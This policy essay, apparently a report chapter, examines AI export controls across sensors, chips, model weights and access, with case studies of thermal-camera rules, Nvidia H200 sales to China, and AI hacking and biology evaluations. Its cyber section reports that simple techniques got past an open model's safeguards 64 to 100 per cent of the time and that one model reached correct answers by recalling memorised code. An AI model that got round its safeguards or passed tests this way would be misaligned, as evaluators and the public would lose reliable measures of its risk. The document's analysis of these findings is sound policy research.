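In January 2020, BIS tried to control the AI that reads such pictures. It put one kind of software into 0Y521, the holding category that Mayer Brown would like it to use for AI models, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) describes the software as a tool for training a neural network to find objects in images taken from above. To fall under the control, a program had to do four things:

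- let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface
- adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on them
- find the object in new images by matching its rotation pattern

The control did not cover programs that did the same job through typed commands instead of a graphical interface, or networks that were already trained. It was so narrow that it can't have inconvenienced many people, and it would have stopped very few from building a detector, since free tools for training this kind of network were already widely available.

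The control was also temporary. An item can stay in the holding category for one year, and BIS can extend that twice if the United States has asked its partners to adopt the same control. The United States asked the Wassenaar Arrangement to do so, but the group didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS used both extensions. A third would have needed a decision by the Under Secretary, published in the official gazette.

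The control appears to have lapsed on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the software in June 2026, but gave 6 January 2023 as the date it would move into the residual class of goods that seldom need a licence, and showed no amendment after January 2022. The continued listing does not show that the control is still in force, since the same table still contains an epoxy resin whose control was due to end in 2016. BIS could have moved the software to another entry, but the table does not indicate that it did.

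### What the controls did to camera makers

American thermal-camera makers have complained about these rules for at least twenty years, and some of their complaints hold up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 *Thermal Imaging Industry Brief* reported on a survey supported by the US Army's night-vision laboratory. American exports of all imaging products rose from $280 million in 2001 to $462 million in 2005, but the American share of world exports fell over the same years, and exports of uncooled cameras dropped by about 64 per cent. Uncooled cameras needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and 67 per cent of the licences that Commerce approved were for the European Union and Japan, so officials were spending most of their effort on sales to allies. Major producers said that they had moved manufacturing abroad or were considering it.

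The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) responded by setting thresholds of 111,000 pixels and 60 frames a second. Cameras within both limits could go to 36 more countries without a licence, provided the buyer wasn't a military user and didn't plan to build them into another product. Exporters had to report the buyers and serial numbers twice a year.

Exports of dual-use uncooled cameras rose by 68 per cent in 2010, to about 74,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in 2012 that this coincided with the new rule. The rule can't have been the whole reason, because sales inside the United States, which had never needed an export licence, jumped at the same time. The relaxation probably helped, but the market was growing quickly anyway.

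BIS estimated that the American share of world exports continued to fall, from 18.6 per cent in 2002 to 8.2 per cent in 2010, while China and South Korea gained the most. The customs categories behind these figures include a good deal besides night-vision equipment, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. American export sales were mostly still growing, but other countries' sales grew faster.

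BIS also found foreign suppliers outside the Wassenaar group for uncooled arrays and cameras of every size, but in 2012 most of the world's suppliers were still in places where governments licensed exports. The firms named 106 foreign competitors, of which 24 were in countries outside the group. Eleven of those were Israeli, two were from Singapore and one was from Taiwan, and all three governments had committed to following the Wassenaar lists. Eight of the remaining ten were Chinese.

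BIS noted that France, home of the leading foreign maker of uncooled arrays, licensed exports significantly less restrictively than the United States and had authorised sales to China. By then, American cameras also contained foreign parts. Of the uncooled-camera companies that bought their detectors from other firms, 52 per cent bought at least some abroad.

By 2019 the industry wanted controls loosened further. O'Bryan (2019), in *Industry Leaders Meet at Photonics West to Discuss Export Controls*, reported a proposal to remove controls on all uncooled cameras up to 640 by 580 pixels. Companies cited losses in the millions of dollars and China's progress in making high-resolution cameras and arrays. BIS didn't go that far, but in February 2024 it stopped requiring licences for sales of many cameras to the armed forces of close allies, after approving thousands of applications and, by its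 own account, refusing none. It acknowledged that companies in many countries, including China, now made such cameras. During the pandemic, people had used them at building entrances to check visitors for fever.

### The satellite precedent

The usual warning about controlling platforms is what happened after the United States returned commercial satellites to the munitions list. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, helped the Chinese work out what had gone wrong, and many in Congress thought this had also helped China build better missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law that moved all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999, and no president could reverse the change alone.

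Foreign customers then needed a State Department licence for American satellites and for any American part in a satellite built elsewhere. The European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded by selling communications satellites advertised as free of American parts, which customers could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. One of them, Chinasat 6B, was launched in 2007.

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, later estimated that the policy had cost its members about $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. It had an incentive to pick a high figure, and the collapse of the telecoms boom after 2000 would have hurt satellite makers under any rules. Still, the European product existed only because of the American law. In January 2013 Congress again let the president move satellites between control lists, and in 2014 the government returned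 most commercial ones to BIS but kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there.

The law achieved Congress's narrow aim of stopping American companies from working with Chinese launch teams, but Chinese rockets became reliable anyway. When a single American component puts a whole product under American export controls, foreign makers have a reason to design the product without it. That incentive now applies to any drone with an American camera. The National Research Council saw a version of this within the United States, where sensor companies could keep their right to export by buying and investing in foreign detectors.

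### Common cameras and scarce detectors

The obvious objection to controlling sensors is that cameras are widely available. A phone-type camera is good enough for a drone in daylight, and thermal cameras are now ordinary products too. China, the country Washington most wants to restrain, makes thermal cameras in quantity, along with most of the world's small drones, and has put its own export controls on drone parts. An American licence requirement for uncooled thermal cameras may inconvenience buyers in Russia or Iran, but it does not affect production in China.

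Defenders of sensor controls can answer that good detectors are still scarce. In the 2012 survey, American firms named 60 foreign competitors in uncooled cameras but only ten in cooled detector arrays, all in Israel or Wassenaar countries. The National Research Council drew a similar distinction between "commodity" sensors, which companies make in volume on short product cycles, and "strategic" ones, which they make in small numbers at high cost. A laboratory can demonstrate a strategic detector years before any factory can produce it reliably. BIS took much the same view in 2024, when it relaxed the rules for finished cameras but kept the licence requirement for detector arrays even for close allies. It also controls read-out circuits, the chips that sit under an array and collect its signals.

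Controlling sensors makes sense for some weapons. A missile that has to pick out an aircraft at long range, or a satellite watching for launches, needs a detector that few companies can make. It is doubtful that this will constrain China for long. By 2009, according to the National Research Council, visitors to a Shanghai institute had reported that it was already building cooled arrays with its own read-out circuits, in formats up to 512 by 1,024 pixels. Controls on the best detectors probably do more to limit countries without such an institute.

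The small size of weapons software is still a weak argument for controlling sensors. The weapons that need the least computing are mostly cheap drones, which mostly use cheap cameras. Scarce detectors go into expensive weapons, whose makers can usually also get the modest processors they need. For the drones that Gupta and Reddie worry about, a sensor control mainly makes the weapon worse at night and at a distance. That gives some protection to the people being targeted, but better software is likely to erode it. A network that can recognise a car from three pixels does as well with a 320-pixel camera as an older network that needed six pixels did with a 640-pixel camera.

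## The case for selling widely and controlling little

American makers of thermal cameras complained for two decades that export controls sent their customers to foreign competitors. Nvidia makes the same complaint about AI chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presents it as a national security argument. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a December talk in Washington, Huang said American firms had "conceded" the world's second-largest technology market by leaving China. He said China's semiconductor industry had kept doubling in size while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

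Huang expects Chinese AI chips to follow the path of Huawei's 5G equipment. Huawei grew large by serving a billion phone users at home with almost no competition, then sold its equipment across the countries in China's Belt and Road programme. Developers build software on the product of whichever company reaches a market first, which makes it hard for that company's customers to switch. Nvidia has this advantage with CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to write for its chips, because code written for CUDA usually needs reworking before it runs on other companies' chips. Huang would still keep sensitive technology from adversaries and give American companies the "best and first", but would sell freely after that.

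Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) estimated that renewed sales could bring Nvidia billions of dollars in lost business. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told reporters of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source" (Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at a hearing in December 2026, saying that Huang and his friends in the administration "stand to make a lot of money from selling out" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

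The administration's reasons overlap with Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Commerce had earlier cited regulatory burden and diplomacy as its reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule.

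### Three separate claims

People who favour selling tend to make three claims together, each of which needs its own evidence. They say that controls don't work, that controls do the United States more harm than good, and that a foreign buyer's dependence on American chips is itself a form of control.

Some people with no chips to sell also claim that controls don't work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling undermines the rules and that developers such as DeepSeek have made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. But it recommends adding more layers of control, including limits on what users can ask a model and checks on who rents computing power, rather than having Washington sell freely.

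Huang has changed his account of smuggling. In December 2025 he joked that a modern AI system weighs two tons and that he "would love to see" somebody smuggle one. A year later he told the Senate he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Neither account is much of an argument for selling. If smuggling was rare, the controls were mostly working, and if it was common, the government could try enforcing them better before dropping them.

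The claim that controls have failed also conflicts with the claim that selling chips creates dependence. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (Fox Business, May 2026) quotes Huang as saying that the Chinese don't need Nvidia's chips because they already have enough. If he was right, selling to them can't make them dependent, because a buyer with enough chips of its own can stop buying at any time. The dependence argument works only if Chinese companies are short of good chips, and in that case withholding chips hurts them too.

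### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there. TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) quotes his post, in which he wrote that 25 per cent would go to the United States and that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had "responded positively".

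The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. BIS reviews applications to export chips below the rule's limits on processing performance and memory speed case by case if the exporter certifies that the sale meets these conditions. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so Alibaba had little chance of getting H200s for use in Malaysia, although it could apply for them in Hangzhou.

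The government's 25 per cent comes from a separate tariff, which Trump imposed the day before that rule under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, 2026). It applies to certain advanced chips that enter the United States but aren't meant for use there (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Tang and Tran point out that the testing requirement brings the chips into the United States, where the tariff applies. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports. The tariff also gives the Treasury a financial interest in approving more sales.

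The main estimate of how many chips the rule allows comes from *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a paper by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It starts from an outside estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and assumes that about half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States. Half of the American total is about 787,500 chips. A similar calculation for AMD's MI325X adds 29,600, and IFP puts the ceiling at about one million to allow for undercounting. Those chips would have roughly four times the computing power of all the AI chips IFP expected China to make in 2026.

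The weakest step is the split between H100s and H200s. Nvidia's cap would be about 540,000 if only a third of the 4.3 million were H200s, and nearly 1.1 million if two-thirds were. Even the lower figure is about twice China's expected output, so the uncertainty doesn't change the main point.

IFP also tested the claim that controls do more harm than good by estimating how much computing power American buyers would lose if Nvidia sold H200s to China. The loss depends on whether the chips already exist. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and few customers were still buying that generation, so selling old stock may take little from American buyers. Making new H200s would use memory that could go into Nvidia's newer B200s. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s use as much memory as 75,000 B200s. Each B200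 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so American buyers would lose about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gained.

That ratio is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers can't increase supply. But Nvidia had already made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production and moved capacity to its newest chips for American customers. Huang's own principle of serving Americans first would rule out most new production for China while memory is this scarce, but the case for selling old stock is much stronger.

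### What reached China

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. If most of these were H200s, BIS had by May approved nearly all the chips that IFP estimated the rule would allow. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Defense Department lists both as alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

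Approved chips were not necessarily delivered. The licence entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

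By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping without explaining why. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would buy about 90,000 H200s, a tenth of the number approved.

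Chinese companies wanted the chips. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a university procurement result from October that listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000 and more than twice Nvidia's reported price. The quoted price of an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year. These are only two prices, but they don't fit Huang's remark that China had all the chips it needed. Beijing was restricting its own companies' purchases. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. If so, those sales also brought orders to Nvidia's Chinese rivals.

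Nvidia's defenders can say that this came too late. They are probably right that Chinese companies mostly chose Nvidia before 2022, whatever their government preferred, and that the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. But Beijing set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the first American rule, so unrestricted sales would at most have slowed that effort. After Washington had cut Chinese companies off, a licence it could withdraw was unlikely to win them back.

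### Whether dependence gives control

Nvidia profits when customers find it inconvenient to switch suppliers, but the American government gains control only if it can threaten to stop sales and stopping them would seriously harm the buyer. Chips the buyer already has keep working for years, so the threat applies only to future orders.

The main reply to the dependence argument is that a buyer can use American chips to train a model that no longer needs them. Adapting a trained model to run on Huawei's chips takes far less effort than training it. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the January 2025 rule on weights, in about ten months. Tencent's full 150,000 could do it in under three weeks, and the company would still have the model if Washington then cut it off. A model that writes good code would also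 make it easier to move other software off CUDA, so the chips could help to weaken the dependence they were supposed to create.

Tang and Tran similarly argue that the H200 sales help Chinese firms train leading models now without changing China's push to build its own chips. They think the imports may serve as a "temporary bridge" until Chinese factories can supply enough chips.

The best answer to this is that no model stays competitive for long, so a developer that wants to keep up needs more and better chips each year. That may well be right, but the case for controlling chips rests on the same premise. If China needs American chips, Washington has to choose between denying them now and selling them in the hope that a later threat to cut them off will be more effective. Selling gives up some of the advantage now for leverage that depends on China failing to catch up in the meantime.

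Several kinds of evidence could show that the dependence was real. If Chinese companies kept choosing Nvidia when Huawei offered comparable chips at a similar price and Beijing let them decide, that would show CUDA was keeping them from switching. High prices for H200s don't show this, since buyers short of chips will pay more for any good one. Another sign would be a fall in orders or investment for Chinese chipmakers when American sales resumed, but Tang and Tran see no such change so far. The most direct evidence would be a concession from Beijing to keep the chips coming.

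Nvidia's halt in November 2026 is a weak test of the dependence argument, because few licensed H200s had arrived and Chinese developers could rent chips abroad. Still, the argument will be considerably stronger if those developers delay new models over the next year because they can't move their work to other chips. It will lose most of its support if they switch within a few months.

The argument is stronger for the rest of the world. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Most countries have no chip industry to protect and no plan to build one, so a government in Brazil or Kenya that equips its data centres with Nvidia chips may depend on them for a long time. Selling to these countries also denies Huawei the export market that Huang worries about.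 The risks are that some of the chips will go on to China and that buyers will notice how often Washington changes its policy. Chatham House already advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control, a worry like the one behind Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system.

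## Which layer each dangerous capability depends on

How much a government gives up by selling chips depends on what the buyer wants to do with them. A drone that recognises tanks needs very little computing, while a company training one of the strongest models needs tens of thousands of chips for months. The table shows which layers are scarce for each of five capabilities that worry governments. A layer is scarce if a rival would struggle to get enough of it when foreign suppliers refused to sell.

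| Capability | Sensors | Chips | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a small drone | Partly: daylight cameras are everywhere, but the best thermal detectors are not | No: a hobbyist's circuit board can run the network | No: anyone with enough labelled images can train one | No: the network runs on board |
| Attacking computer networks | No: attacks use none | Partly: an attack needs few, but building the strongest models takes many | Yes, for some months: the best files are secret until open models catch up | Yes, for some months: only vetted customers get the strongest hacking models |
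| Making biological weapons | No: the AI part needs none | No: one person's questions take little computing | Perhaps: the holder of a copy can remove its safeguards | Perhaps: a provider can block dangerous questions, but laboratory skill is the bigger obstacle |
| Training a leading model | No: the data is mostly text and code | Yes: a run takes tens of thousands | Partly: a copy of a strong model replaces most of the training | Yes: rented chips do the same work as owned ones |
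| Analysing intelligence in bulk | Partly: satellites and receivers supply the material, but many states have them | Yes: the number needed grows with the material and the depth of analysis | No: open models can do much of the work | No: agencies are unlikely to send secrets to a foreign provider |

### Recognising targets

The best-known evidence that dangerous AI can be small is two cases that Gupta and Reddie cite, the Ukrainian drones with Jetson Orin boards and the Zhousidun images of destroyers. They say an Orin is about 14 times less powerful than an H200, which matches Nvidia's published ratings of 275 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers for the largest Orin and 3,958 trillion for the H200. Both ratings assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Without that shortcut, the Orin manages about 137 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 1,100, less than a quarter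 of BIS's 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's smaller Orin boards, which suit a small drone's battery better, are roughly 40 to 200 times less powerful than the H200 at their original ratings.

Their other comparison, that the networks are a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, is less exact. It holds for language models with a few billion parameters, but Google has published one with 270 million, only about 90 times the size of a three-million-parameter network. Neither ratio matters much because the task needs so little computing. Suppose such a network takes ten billion operations to process one image. Video at 30 frames a second then needs 300 billion operations a second, about 0.2 per cent of what the largest Orin can do. It would also use about 5 per cent of the rated capacity of a processor that Rockchip, a Chinese company, makes for cheap hobbyist boards, which is rated at six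 trillion operations a second. Real chips run well below their ratings, but both would still have much more capacity than the network needs.

Training the network also takes little computing. Learning from an image takes roughly three times as much computing as recognising its contents, so showing the network 10,000 images a hundred times would take about 3 × 10^16 operations. One gaming card could do that in under an hour. The threshold in the January 2025 rule on weights, 10^26 operations, was about three billion times higher.

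Good training images are harder to get. The Zhousidun dataset takes its name from the Chinese word for Aegis, the American system that connects a destroyer's radar to its missiles. Gupta, Reddie and several colleagues studied the dataset in 2024 and trained a standard image detector on it. The dataset shows that somebody in China wanted such a detector and could collect images for it, but not that any Chinese weapon carries one. Pictures taken from above in good weather also prepare a detector poorly for use in an anti-ship missile, which sees its target from a low angle through haze, smoke and decoys.

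Armies in combat collect much better images than anyone can find online, which gives Ukraine and Russia an advantage that no export licence affects. Data is not one of the four layers, and although a government can keep its own recordings secret, it can't stop an opponent from filming tanks.

Large models could still matter indirectly, because a developer can use one to label thousands of images and then train a small network on the labels. Downloadable models already label images well enough, so a limit on chips would slow the work only slightly. Of the four layers, only sensor controls might weaken such a weapon, mainly at night and at long range.

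### Attacking computer networks

Hacking depends much more on having a strong general model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much more in July 2026, when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

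The first was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. The stages are reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing its memory, and finally running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent, and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 flaws.

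The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

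The tests have several limitations. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help than these scores suggest. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted the testers to a few tests, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through, so a bank with a competent security team would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but didn't prevent it from attempting any of the attacks.

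The assessment was out of date within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would be more than double GLM-5.2's score. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute also found in October that the new model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled.

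Estimates of the remaining gap vary with the test. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the earlier GLM-5.2, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

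Anthropic found a much smaller gap between the two companies' models, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but the Japanese and American government tests also found a large improvement. The security firm Irregular found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar set.

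Some of these scores probably overstate what the models can do against unfamiliar software. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Closed models do the same, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between open and closed models.

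An attacker who has a model needs few chips to use it. UK AISI estimated that an attempt on the simulated network that used the full 100 million tokens allowed cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices. Many attackers also don't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an open model which criminals can run in private is a bigger threat than a stronger one that only vetted customers can use. That is plausible for ordinary crime, but a government trying to break into well-defended networks has more reason to want the strongest model.

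Chips matter more to the company building the model, but Z.ai's example complicates this. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A company with one strong base model can therefore more than double its model's hacking score without another full training run, though the further training may still take a lot of computing.

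Extra computing at run time doesn't easily make up for a weaker model. Baptista and Chen also report a timed test by Z.ai in which models had to develop attacks. GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 had finished 181 and 247. Tripling the time let the Chinese model finish 24 per cent more tasks, still well short of Mythos 5's two-hour total. If that pattern is general, a rival can't match a closed model just by running an open one for longer, and keeping the best weights secret is valuable while the gap lasts.

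How long access controls can limit AI hacking capabilities depends partly on Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence after a short safety review with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, deliberately reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Others may be able to restore that ability by retraining the model. If they can't, reducing a model's hacking ability before release would protect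 the public better than any licence Washington could require.

### Making biological weapons

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. They worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled rebuilding a virus from its genetic code.

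AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of those without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

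The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists over one summer, but much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, we would expect about ten people to finish with AI and five without, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

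The trial also provides little evidence about today's models, which are far stronger than those of mid-2025, and it included no trained biologists. Beginners mostly lack practical skills, such as keeping cells alive and noticing contamination. Someone who already has those skills might gain more from advice on which experiment to try next. A similar trial with current models and experienced laboratory workers would be more useful to a government than another benchmark of written answers.

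Chip controls would do little here, because one person asking a model for laboratory advice uses very little computing, and specialised biology models such as AlphaFold 2 are small compared with language models. If a model could coach a beginner through the work, controls on access and weights would matter most. The delay between closed and open models might be quite different from the delay in hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. For now, restricting the materials and checking who orders DNA would probably do more than any control on the AI.

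### Training leading models and running them in bulk

Training a leading model from scratch is the capability that most clearly depends on the number of chips. Some researchers have recently argued that even this is changing, because developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when they run it. For example, they can have the model reason longer, or produce a hundred answers and pick the best.

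Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds ignore computing done after training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations and doesn't count the computing a developer uses afterwards. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computing at run time. If so, a Chinese company could do the training in about six weeks on 760 rented H100s, the most that BIS's November 2026 rule allows at one site without a licence. The hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured, and the GLM-5.3 timings suggest that computing at run time is a poor substitute for training in at least one important field.

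Even where extra computing at run time can replace computing in training, the developer has to use it again for every question. Suppose a model uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token, and the developer has it write a hundred answers of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best. Each question then takes 2 × 10^17 operations, so after about 500 million questions the developer has used up the 10^26 operations it saved in training. A research team with a few thousand hard problems would use only a tiny fraction of that, while a service with hundreds of millions of users would reach it within days. Run-time computing therefore helps a rival who wants a few excellent answers, such as one new exploit, much more than one who wants to use AI widely.

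Bulk intelligence analysis falls into the second group. Agencies don't publish how many chips they use, but DeepSeek has published figures for its own service. On one day in early 2025, about 1,800 H800s processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. More than half of the input was repeated text that needed little new computation.

Suppose an agency collects 100 million messages a day. Summarizing each in 200 tokens would produce 20 billion tokens, and a few hundred chips could handle that along with the reading. If the model instead reasoned for 10,000 tokens about each message, looking for connections and hidden meanings, it would generate a trillion tokens a day. That is six times what DeepSeek's service generated, so the agency would need about 11,000 H800s.

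A limit on chip sales therefore wouldn't stop a large state from summarising its intercepts, but it would restrict how much reasoning a model could do on each one, and how much else the same chips could do. Renting chips is a poor way round the limit here, because an agency has good reasons not to send its intercepts to a commercial data centre in another country. Controls on model access fail against an agency that runs its own copy. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of running models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

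### Whether small weapons discredit chip controls

Gupta and Reddie conclude from cases like the Jetson drones that limits on computing give false reassurance. They are right about target recognition, because no plausible threshold would affect a network that trains on a gaming card in under an hour. On present evidence, they are also right about biological weapons.

Controlling another layer wouldn't necessarily work better. Apart from scarce detectors in expensive weapons, nothing a government could license would stop a determined army from getting a drone that recognises tanks. The sensible response, with or without chip controls, is mostly to defend against such drones.

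Some of Gupta and Reddie's evidence also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The Chinese models they cite, DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, needed a great deal of computing, even though their makers used chips that the rules allowed. This is a reason to change which chips the rules restrict rather than to abandon the restrictions. Gupta and Reddie's inference fails for training leading models and analysing intelligence in bulk, because the number of chips limits what a rival can do.

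Hacking is the hard case, because the capability appears first in models that take enormous computing to build and then becomes available to anyone with a modest server. Chip controls can't stop a criminal gang from running GLM-5.3, but they may affect how soon Z.ai can match the next American model. Supporters of chip controls have to show that any delay is useful. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A few months is enough to fix many flaws, but the delay does little good unless defenders have the stronger model and use it to look for them.

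## How chips and rented computing reach barred users

Limits on chip sales can slow a rival's training only if the rival can't get the chips another way. Chinese companies have smuggled chips, usually through a buyer in a permitted country. They have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which American law generally allowed until BIS's rule of November 2026.

### Counting smuggled chips

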